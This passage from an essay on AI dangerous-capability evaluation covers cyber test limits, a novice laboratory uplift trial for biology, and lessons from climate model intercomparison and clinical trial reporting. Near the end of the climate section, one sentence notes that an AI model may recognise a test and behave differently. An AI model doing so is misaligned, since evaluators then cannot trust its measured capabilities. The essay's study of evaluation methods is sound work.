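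Companies also choose which successes to publicise. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but could not tell under what conditions the model had found the flaws or how much people had helped. A list of striking finds leaves out the total they were selected from, so readers cannot work out how often the model fails. Anthropic now does better on this point. Its *About this dashboard* defines "candidates" as everything Claude flagged before anyone checked it, and distinguishes these from findings that outside security firms have reviewed.

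Active defenders remain the largest omission. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents on a set of open test networks, reported that results varied between repeated runs and that agents walked into decoys and left warning signs when the network was defended. The Zero Energy results have made the finding about reliability out of date, at least for GPT-6.2 Astra on that network, but they don't address the finding about stealth because nobody was there to respond. Irregular's results give some reason to think that stealth is improving more slowly, since GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on its evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%.

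Testers also supply the intent by telling the model to attack, and they rarely measure scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. An attack on a passive target also cannot show whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will gain more because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely.

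So far, the growth in real attacks has come from simpler methods than the hardest tests measure. In September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks by late November. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses and were largely combining existing hacking software with cheap models. Zero Energy tested whether a model could defeat good security without help, which these attackers had not needed to do. Even so, the rise was a reason to reconsider whether the quiet summer showed that the tests exaggerated the danger.

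## Do test scores predict what novices achieve in a laboratory?

Only a laboratory trial can show whether high scores on biology questions carry over to laboratory work. In 2026 researchers published a study of novices working at computers and a large trial of novices in a laboratory. Both used leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between models cannot easily explain why the results differed so much.

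### Large gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments hard problems from eight sets of biology tests. The longest problems took up to 13 hours. People with only the internet got about 5% of answers right, and people who also had AI got more than 17%, which made them about three and a half times as likely to be right. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

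On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for virologists. AI failed to help on only one of the eight sets, a long design exercise in virology. People with AI averaged 53.4% on it and people without AI 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI added little because everyone received the key published paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of AI's value to novices may lie in finding the right source. But the organisers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so it is hard to conclude much from this result.

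The best models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with a model, even when the task involves no laboratory work.

Six of the eight sets relied on ten people without a science background, who alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random. Some participants had tested language models before. Typical novices may gain a different amount, but these flaws are unlikely to explain a rise from 5% to 28% on the virology test.

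### The Active Site trial

Active Site, an American non-profit, ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours each.

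The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The first task was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce the virus. A fifth task was to measure RNA, a form of genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

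*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes precautions against bias. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. The AI group's models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Active Site blocked AI tools for the internet group, and only four people later admitted to using them occasionally. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples so that the scientists assessing them did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, partly funded the study and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

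The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. The paper and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* give these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
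| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The largest gain was in cell culture, where the difference narrowly missed the usual level of significance (P = 0.059). People with AI also completed that task about six days sooner. The team divided the tasks that followed the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in DNA assembly. After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

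### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. With two more completions, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to more than doubling it. The trial was large enough to detect the gap the team had planned for, with success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

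The nine were probably also unusually able or persistent. The organisers supplied the DNA for virus production, so a person could fail at DNA assembly and still produce the virus. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other, about four people would have managed both. Random assignment can easily put one or two more unusually able or persistent people in one group than in the other, enough to decide which group does better.

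The trial is more informative about how many novices can do the work at all. Four of the 77 novices in the AI group succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for that group's completion rate extends only to about 13%, well below what most forecasters expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with only the internet and 27% with AI. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They overestimated how many novices would succeed, so Donoughe's complaint that scientists exaggerate how hard their knowledge is to pass on does not fit them.

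The surprise had little effect on the forecasters' view of the danger. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### When the advice was wrong

DNA assembly was the only task in which the AI group did worse. Its first step is done entirely on a computer, where a language model should be most useful. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. The original paper reported that models frequently gave wrong answers, but that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the required DNA, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main difficulty.

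In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND checked which pieces people had used. Many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. According to the laboratory notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had an approach that could have worked. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count of 56.

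Rodriguez and colleagues say that success at the hands-on step could be as high as 41%, and there are two good reasons to treat this as an upper figure. People who worked out the right approach were probably more careful or better informed than those who didn't, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. The count of 29 is also based on each person's last attempt, so it leaves out anyone who started with a workable approach, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong one. It could therefore omit hands-on failures but not successes, because success requires a workable approach.

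The 41% also does not measure the effect of bad advice. A participant may have used the wrong pieces because the model was wrong, the question was vague, or the participant ignored a correct answer. To separate these causes, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to receive correct advice. In the internet group, 18% of participants completed the task with no model to advise them.

If all 31 people with an unworkable approach had used a workable one and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task. By this rough estimate, avoiding the mistakes would have doubled the AI group's success rate from 16% to 32%. That would have been a substantial advantage over the internet group, but about two-thirds of the AI group would still have failed.

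Mistakes in DNA assembly also can't explain why only 18% of the AI group managed virus production, because the organisers supplied the DNA for that task. Completing all three core tasks requires producing the virus, so perfect advice on DNA assembly could have raised overall completion from 5% to 18% at most, unless it had also freed up time for the virus work. Bad advice may have held people back in virus production too, but the count of DNA pieces isn't evidence of that. On the figures available, errors in the choice of DNA pieces and method explain part of the low success rate, but hands-on difficulty or other causes must explain much of it.

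The Active Site team chose its models partly for their scores on tests of virology, laboratory protocols and DNA assembly, yet the models often gave novices wrong answers about DNA assembly. One likely reason is that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while novices may leave out what the model needs to know and may not recognise a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse on poorly written questions than newer models do. A benchmark made of experts' questions is therefore a doubtful guide to what a model will tell a beginner, even if every question is sound.

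People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### How each group reads the result

Weapons scholars can take the low completion rates as support for their view. About 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a fully equipped laboratory, materials and eight weeks of paid time, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which fits the view that some skills are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Kathleen Vogel, who studied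 the poliovirus experiment, was on the trial's advisory board.

Cell culture fits this view less well. The team had expected it to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of novices taught themselves with the internet alone. Jia and colleagues cite student numbers as evidence that beginners can learn basic skills quickly, but this result is stronger evidence because the novices had no teachers.

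Model evaluators think the trial's result reflects the models of the time, which gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and they expect that a trial with better models could find more uplift. That expectation is reasonable, but it is a prediction about people based on a test of models. SecureBio also has a stake in the answer because it builds benchmarks, and Nelly Mak is an author of both the reanalysis and a piece SecureBio published nine days earlier attacking the tacit knowledge argument. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the count from the notebooks, though it doesn't mean the count is wrong.

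Before the reanalysis, SecureBio warned that people might read a slightly misjudged trial as evidence of no risk, even though its design could not have detected the risk. That warning fits this trial, because its completion rates were low. But the low rates are also evidence against the largest effects that forecasters had expected, so the trial was still quite informative.

Trial methodologists would start with completion, the outcome that the team had named in advance. The trial found no difference, but its interval is too wide to rule one out. They would treat most of the other results as hypotheses for the next trial to test. The P-value of 0.059 for cell culture comes from a one-sided test of whether AI helped, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gain in cell culture was significant (P = 0.025), but that comparison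 excludes people who dropped out, so it is weaker evidence.

The lead at 21 of 22 steps is also weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps are not independent. People had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, and the same people worked on all the tasks. The team's analysis of how far people progressed is better evidence. From it, the team estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

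Models from mid-2025 probably helped novices somewhat with parts of the work, but they did not enable most of them to complete it. The Los Alamos pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, also suggests some benefit, but it had only five people in each group. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the computer study and the Active Site trial that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The overall results fit this conclusion, but the DNA task complicates it because the models often failed at the digital part.

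The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site team found no sign that previous experience changed the benefit, but it could check this only for cell culture and only among people with very little experience.

### Correlates of uplift

SecureBio has proposed combining cheap tests with occasional trials to find "correlates of uplift". The term comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response that predicts whether a vaccine will work. For AI, researchers would search a trial's chat logs for places where a model's advice had helped people or misled them, then find or write test questions that cover the same points. If differences in models' scores matched differences in how much the models helped people,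 evaluators could estimate a new model's uplift before its release without running another trial.

Rodriguez and colleagues took a first step in their reanalysis by identifying a mistake that mattered in the laboratory and checking whether newer models still make it. A reader of SecureBio's proposal had suggested almost the same analysis for the Active Site trial, but warned that it would require many assumptions and probably not give a clear answer. The main assumption is that people who avoid one mistake will succeed, but they may fail at the next step.

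One trial is also too few to calibrate a test. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models, so it gives one estimate of uplift for a mixture of models. To learn how uplift changes with a benchmark score, researchers need trials of models with clearly different scores, and then at least one more trial to check the prediction. Each trial's uncertainty also carries over to the benchmark. If the true effect on a typical task could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62, a benchmark calibrated against it will give equally vague predictions.

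Some newer tests might correlate usefully with what novices achieve. The routine tasks in OpenAI's new benchmark require models to interpret raw laboratory results, which a struggling novice might need them to do. Turner describes another test, from November 2026, in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself with harmless organisms. Both are closer to laboratory work than a quiz is, but neither involves a beginner who might misunderstand the model or ask it the wrong question.

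MATS's *Active Site*, a project description from a research training programme, outlines Active Site's proposal for a simulated laboratory based on the records of real novices in a trial. A user or an AI agent would choose an experimental step and receive a result based on what happened to comparable participants. A related project would use the data to estimate how participants might have done with a different model, then check those estimates against real results that the researchers had held back. Such a simulation could test a new model quickly, but it would be least reliable when the model's advice involved something that no participant had tried.

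### Results that expire

The results of the Active Site trial mostly reflect models older than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because participants received GPT-5 at the start of the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended on 22 August 2025. The paper is dated 18 February 2026. When Rodriguez and colleagues explained what had gone wrong with the DNA task, OpenAI was about to release GPT-6.2 Astra.

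The internet group's results will last longer because they do not depend on the quality of any model. METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead the trial, points out that people had previously disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI. Researchers can also use these results to plan how many participants future trials need, if they recruit similar people and set similar tasks.

METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, with several models in each, and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on every release. The completed trial cost $1.9 million. By METR's figures, the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to develop and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so cost is less of an obstacle to trials than SecureBio's comparison suggests, even though benchmarks are cheap to rerun. According to METR, trials are limited by a shortage of people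 who can organise them, since this one took four people more than a year. Adding a model to a trial already under way costs little.

The plan would leave companies relying on benchmarks for months at a time. METR considers that tolerable if the risk of misuse is low and the company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result. It makes an exception for irreversible releases. Once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot withdraw it, even if a trial later finds substantial uplift.

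### The 2026 trials

Active Site recruited people for two further eight-week rounds in 2026. It advertised for people with humanities degrees for the first, from 26 June to 21 August (*Humanities Research Fellow*), and for people from a wider range of fields for the second, from 24 September to 20 November (*Research Protocol Technician*). In both, participants would work with or without AI on DNA assembly, cell culture and getting DNA into human cells. The advertisements do not name the AI models, and no results had appeared by early December.

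These rounds may be too small to settle the main question. Both advertisements say each recruit will work alongside about 40 others. If that is everyone in a round, the two rounds together would have little more than half as many people as the 2025 trial. If about 6% of people without AI complete the tasks, the rounds could reliably detect an effect of AI only if it raised that rate to nearly 30%. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. The humanities graduates may also find the work harder than the 2025 participants did, so those with AI should be compared with people in the same round who don't have it.

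The DNA task may be more informative than overall completion. If bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, many more people with 2026 models should choose a workable approach, and many of them should make the DNA. If many more choose a workable approach but hardly any more make the DNA, the main obstacle was probably the laboratory work.

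## Can groups share a method while disagreeing about results? The climate record

People who disagree about the Active Site trial are at least arguing about the same experiment, whereas climate modellers in the early 1980s had no shared experiment to argue about. Each research centre built its own computer model, chose its own experiments and mostly analysed the results itself. When two centres got different answers, nobody could easily tell whether the models or the experiments were responsible. Today the centres run the same core experiments and publish the output for anyone to examine, though they still build rival models that give different answers.

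### From private results to common experiments

*Celebrating Two Decades of the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison*, by Potter, Bader and colleagues, describes an anniversary meeting where the Canadian modeller George Boer recalled that modellers used to be "fiercely protective" of their results. In the first comparisons, models differed widely in the cloud cover, rainfall and even temperature they gave for the present climate. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, reports that calculations of the heat radiating through a cloudless sky differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps only about 4 watts per square metre.

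In 1984 the American scientist Robert Cess led the first organised comparison of climate models, to find out why some warmed more than others. Each group warmed and cooled the sea surface in its model by 2°C and reported a few global averages. With results from 19 models, Cess and his collaborators showed that the main reason was differences in how the models handled clouds. They wrote that they could not have been so confident with only one model.

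In 1989 Lawrence Gates persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund a permanent coordinating group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI). In its first large project, groups ran models of the atmosphere with the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice for 1979 to 1988, and the same recommended values for sunlight and carbon dioxide. Joining was voluntary, but PCMDI offered free supercomputer time, which helped to attract 12 modelling groups. Many had never been able to run their model for longer than a year. After long negotiation, the modellers, PCMDI and other scientists agreed on which results the groups would hand over.

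The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, followed in the mid-1990s for models that also simulate the ocean. It first collected simulations of a steady climate, and its second phase added a standard experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. By 1997 the archives held tens of thousands of files in many formats. From the third phase, planned in 2003, every variable had one name and every file had the same structure. Rewriting their output to fit was a burden on the modelling groups, so PCMDI supplied software to help. More than 1,200 scientists used the third phase's data, in over 300 journal articles. PCMDI credits its work with changing the culture of climate research, so that researchers now expect access to the output of other people's models.

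The project then grew too large for its members. The fifth phase had 37 experiments (there was no formal fourth), and groups felt obliged to run them all. For the sixth, Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*, set out a smaller price of entry. A group had to use the common data standards, simulate the climate from 1850 to 2014, and run four core experiments:

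- the atmosphere alone, with observed sea temperatures
- a steady climate from before industrialisation
- carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year
- a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide.

Modelling groups typically ran these simulations anyway while developing a model, so the compulsory part added little work. Researchers could also propose optional sets of experiments, but the organisers approved a set only if at least eight modelling groups had committed to running it. Phase 6 included 49 groups and 322 experiments.

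### What the centres agreed and what they left open

The agreement covers the inputs to each experiment and the format of the results. Each centre decides how to represent clouds, which optional experiments to run and what to conclude. Models don't have to meet a performance standard, so a model with strange results still enters the archive. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses CMIP's results heavily but is a separate organisation, so a modelling centre can take part in CMIP without accepting the IPCC's conclusions.

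One example of a shared method is the experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. At that rate the concentration doubles in about 70 years, and the warming at that point is called the transient climate response. If one centre gets 1.5°C and another 2.5°C, they may disagree about which is more realistic, but both know exactly what the numbers mean. The climate modellers therefore have a common measure within what Galison would call their trading zone. Dangerous capability testers have no comparable standard for uplift ratios.

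### Where phase 7 stands

Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* that more than 30 centres are expected to take part in the seventh phase. Centres must still run the core experiments to take part, and these now also include a simulation of recent history and short experiments that measure how strongly human influences heat the planet. CMIP no longer endorses the optional projects. They register instead, and 42 have done so.

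The main new feature is a "fast track", a small set of experiments timed for the IPCC's next assessment. The organisers surveyed centres about an early version. According to *Fast Track v1 survey analysis ANONYMISED*, the scenarios of future emissions were the only experiments that every responding centre planned to run. One respondent dismissed ten-year climate predictions as "not skilful, too expensive". The organisers can recommend an experiment, but each centre decides whether it is worth the computer time.

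The rules on documentation have become stricter. Before publishing data, a centre must describe its model in a standard form, which volunteers from other centres help to review, and its files must pass automatic checks. CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), from the project's coordinating office, announced on 4 June that the archive was ready for data, later than the planned date of 11 May. By 16 November scientists were presenting early results at a seminar, EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026). Time is short. CLIVAR, an international programme on the ocean and climate, is planning a workshop on the new data for January 2027 and gives the IPCC's deadline as 15 March. As of May, governments had not agreed when the IPCC should publish.

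Sharing inputs also spreads errors between groups. In February 2026 the coordinating office told centres about an error in the shared ozone data for simulations of the past. Somebody in the community had noticed a jump between the pre-industrial and historical figures. The corrected historical data contained about 10% more ozone, and CMIP's leaders asked centres that had used the data to repeat their simulations if they could. Comparing the models with each other might never have revealed the problem, because every model that used the file had the same error. It was found because the data were public and anyone could report a problem on an open website.

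### Why models lost their equal votes

For years the IPCC mostly used the average of climate models as its best estimate of future warming, and the spread between them as the uncertainty. Critics called this "model democracy". The method treats each model as an independent estimate, but modelling centres borrow code and ideas from one another, and some enter several versions of one model. If two models share a faulty treatment of clouds, their agreement about clouds is little more evidence than one model's result.

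The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose there are n models with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 30 models and an invented correlation of 0.3, the formula gives about 3. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise this above 3.3. The formula also assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average, but in phase 6 they did not.

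Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, pointed out that a group of "hot models" in phase 6 warmed more than other evidence supported. The usual measure is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled. The team's longer account in Carbon Brief, *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), reports a sensitivity above 5°C in 18% of the phase 6 models. A large review in 2020 used temperature records, evidence of ancient climates and the physics of individual processes to estimate a 90% chance that the true value lies between 2.2°C and 4.9°C. If the remaining 10% splits evenly, the chance of a value above 4.9°C is about 5%. Giving every phase 6 model equal weight would have more than tripled that estimate.

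The hot models belonged to a new generation that treated clouds, ice and water in more sophisticated ways, and making one process more realistic can change a model's overall warming unpredictably. But many of the hottest models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also had trouble simulating it.

The IPCC's 2021 report therefore stopped relying on the simple average of the models. It combined three studies that had weighted models by how well they matched observed warming, and added results from a simpler model adjusted to the best evidence on sensitivity. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than that average, depending on future emissions.

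This solved the problem for global temperature, but people studying regional rainfall, for example, still had only the full set of models. As a shortcut, Hausfather and colleagues suggested using only models with a transient climate response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C. This reproduces the IPCC's global projections but discards 40% of the models. The IPCC gave that range only about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, so the remaining models cannot represent the full uncertainty. Hausfather and colleagues recommend keeping the hot models for studies of unlikely but severe warming. Researchers can also use every model to study what happens when the world has warmed by 2°C, whatever the year, but they then need a separate estimate of when that will be.

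The evidence against the hot models came from thermometer readings and traces of ancient climates. Counting how many models agreed could not have identified the hot ones.

### A shared language for doubt

The IPCC's authors include physicists, ecologists and economists, who express uncertainty in different ways. In 2000 Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider proposed a common vocabulary that tied levels of confidence to ranges of probability, but chapter teams adapted it as they saw fit. A four-page note in 2005 let each of the IPCC's three working groups choose among several approaches. It still defined confidence as a chance of being right, with "high confidence" meaning about eight chances in ten.

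The 2010 guidance gave all three groups one system and separated two ideas that the earlier versions had mixed. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, base confidence on the evidence, which can be limited, medium or robust, and on how far it and the experts agree, which can be low, medium or high. The result is one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and readers should not interpret it as a probability. Probabilities have their own terms:

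| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Climate sensitivity shows how the two scales work together. The 2021 report drew on several largely independent lines of evidence that pointed to similar values, which justified high confidence. It gives a "likely" range of 2.5°C to 4°C, meaning a chance of at least 66% that sensitivity falls within it. It also gives a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper. Readers can therefore conclude that a value above 5°C is improbable, but that the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against a value below 2°C, which a single probability would not have conveyed.

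The guidance also tells authors how to reach such judgements. They must explain in the text what evidence they used and how they weighed it. If one finding depends on another, they should judge the two separately, so that strong evidence about a consequence does not hide weak evidence about its cause. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident, so the guidance suggests that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. Authors should also describe unlikely outcomes that would do great damage.

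Authors have not applied the system evenly. In a study published in 2022, Astrid Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than other experts and followed it more often. Authors' confidence rose more with the strength of the evidence than with the level of agreement, although the guidance asks them to consider both. They also gave a likelihood term a wider range of probabilities when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence", in effect merging the scales that the guidance had tried to separate. This seems reasonable, since anyone who trusts the evidence less might widen the range, but it means that "likely" had no fixed meaning even among the people who wrote the reports.

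Janzwood's 2020 study, *Confident, likely, or both?*, examined three special reports that the IPCC published after its 2013–14 assessment, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and ice. Critics had already complained that IPCC authors applied confidence and likelihood terms inconsistently and that the differences between the two scales were unclear, but the IPCC had not revised its guidance. Janzwood found that the use of confidence terms had continued to grow sharply. These terms are easier to attach to a finding than a probability is, but they tell the reader less. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argued that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement seemed to mean little more than "we think that", and that people translate such words into widely different numbers.

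### The ice that was left out

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, which are potentially the most dangerous contribution to sea-level rise.

The previous report, in 2001, had judged a major loss of ice from West Antarctica very unlikely this century. Scientists then saw glaciers speed up in ways that the ice models did not reproduce. By the time of the 2007 report, they could no longer defend the old judgement and could not agree on a new one. The report's summary said that its projections left these changes out and that it could not give an upper limit for sea-level rise. It added that faster ice flow might contribute another 10 to 20 centimetres if it grew in step with temperature. But many readers will remember a range and forget its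 conditions, so 59 centimetres, the top of the projected range, looked like the worst case.

Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer reconstructed the decision from interviews and IPCC documents. They found that new scientific evidence explained only part of it. The way the IPCC had chosen its authors and divided them into writing groups also made it harder to agree on a projection. Oppenheimer had been an IPCC author, so he knew the process from the inside but was not wholly detached from it.

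The authors had a good scientific reason not to invent a number, but by requiring agreement before they would give a figure, they left out the risk they understood least. Someone deciding how high to build a sea wall may need an honest account of the worst plausible case more than a precise range for everything else.

The 2021 report dealt with the same problem differently. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. It separately described a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome in which the ice sheets become unstable and the sea rises by nearly 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150. The report assigned low confidence to those figures but said that they could not be ruled out. This let scientists include the outcome without agreeing on how probable it was, as long as they agreed that the evidence did not exclude it.

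### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators could copy CMIP's small core of compulsory experiments. CMIP's members already ran those experiments, and they never had to agree on what makes a good climate model. AI developers also run many similar tests, so they could agree on a few common tasks, baselines and reporting formats without first settling whether a high score on a virology test means danger. They would still have to watch for shared errors. Several companies' evaluations include SecureBio's virology test, and if its questions measure the wrong skill, agreement between those companies' results does not make them any sounder.

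Separating likelihood from confidence would also help. The Active Site team estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI had helped novices, depending on the task. That range is at least "likely" on the IPCC's scale. But the estimate comes from a single trial of models that are now out of date, so confidence that it applies to current models should be low. Reporting only the probability or only the weakness of the evidence would be incomplete. The survey of IPCC authors suggests that virologists and security testers would need practice with such terms, and numbers beside the words, before they used them in the same way.

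Other parts of the climate record are a poorer guide for AI evaluation. CMIP publishes its experiments and the models' output, so an outsider could find the ozone error. AI companies own their models, and a published test may help an attacker or leak into the next model's training data. Climate scientists also share a body of physics and have more than a century of temperature measurements to compare their models with. AI evaluators have no accepted theory connecting a benchmark score to what a person can do in a laboratory, and only a few trials with people to compare their results with. If one company's tests gave much more alarming results than everyone else's, evaluators would have little outside evidence to show whether those tests were wrong or the others had missed something.

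CMIP also moves much more slowly than AI testing. Planning for its phase 6 began in 2013, and the first data appeared in 2018. SecureBio had about three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Even CMIP's fast track would be far too slow for that, although a fixed set of automated tasks could take far less time than a climate simulation.

The atmosphere also does not react to being studied, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. A company may benefit from a low score, and an attacker can look for whatever the testers missed. Evaluators should therefore combine results differently from climate scientists, who had good reason to give the hot models less weight because there is only one climate and they want the best estimate of how it will respond. An attacker can choose among many AI models and will use the most helpful one available, so even a carefully weighted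 average across models could badly understate the danger.

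## Do reporting checklists improve evidence? Clinical AI and frontier models

Climate modellers agreed to run the same experiments, but medical researchers have often agreed only on a list of what every paper must disclose. Their main list for randomised trials, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), appeared in 1996, and hundreds of journals now endorse it. When hospitals began using AI, researchers extended the list to cover it. In 2025 a group of AI evaluators wrote a comparable list for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. That list is too new for anyone to know its effects, but the medical lists have a track record.

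### Stored data and living patients

Machine learning researchers usually test a medical model on stored data. They train it on some old scans or records and count how often it gets the rest right. The test is cheap and repeatable, and rival teams can try their models on the same cases. Clinicians want to know whether patients do better when the model is used, which depends on things that stored data leave out. A hospital may have a different scanner, a doctor may ignore the model's advice, or the correct diagnosis may come too late to change the treatment. A program that estimates the probability that a mole is cancerous can't help the patient until somebody decides how high that probability must be for a doctor to remove the mole.

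By 2020 most of the evidence on medical AI was still the kind used in machine learning. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) complained in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* that recent publications consisted of early validation on computers. Their May 2019 search of the American trial registry found 316 trials of AI, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results.

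Two results from 2026 show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which a system called MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. This is more demanding than a multiple-choice exam because the system had to decide what information to seek. But there were no real patients whom unnecessary tests could harm, and no doctor had to decide whether to trust the system. The physicians' score is a human baseline, so it does not show how much the system would help a physician.

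*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

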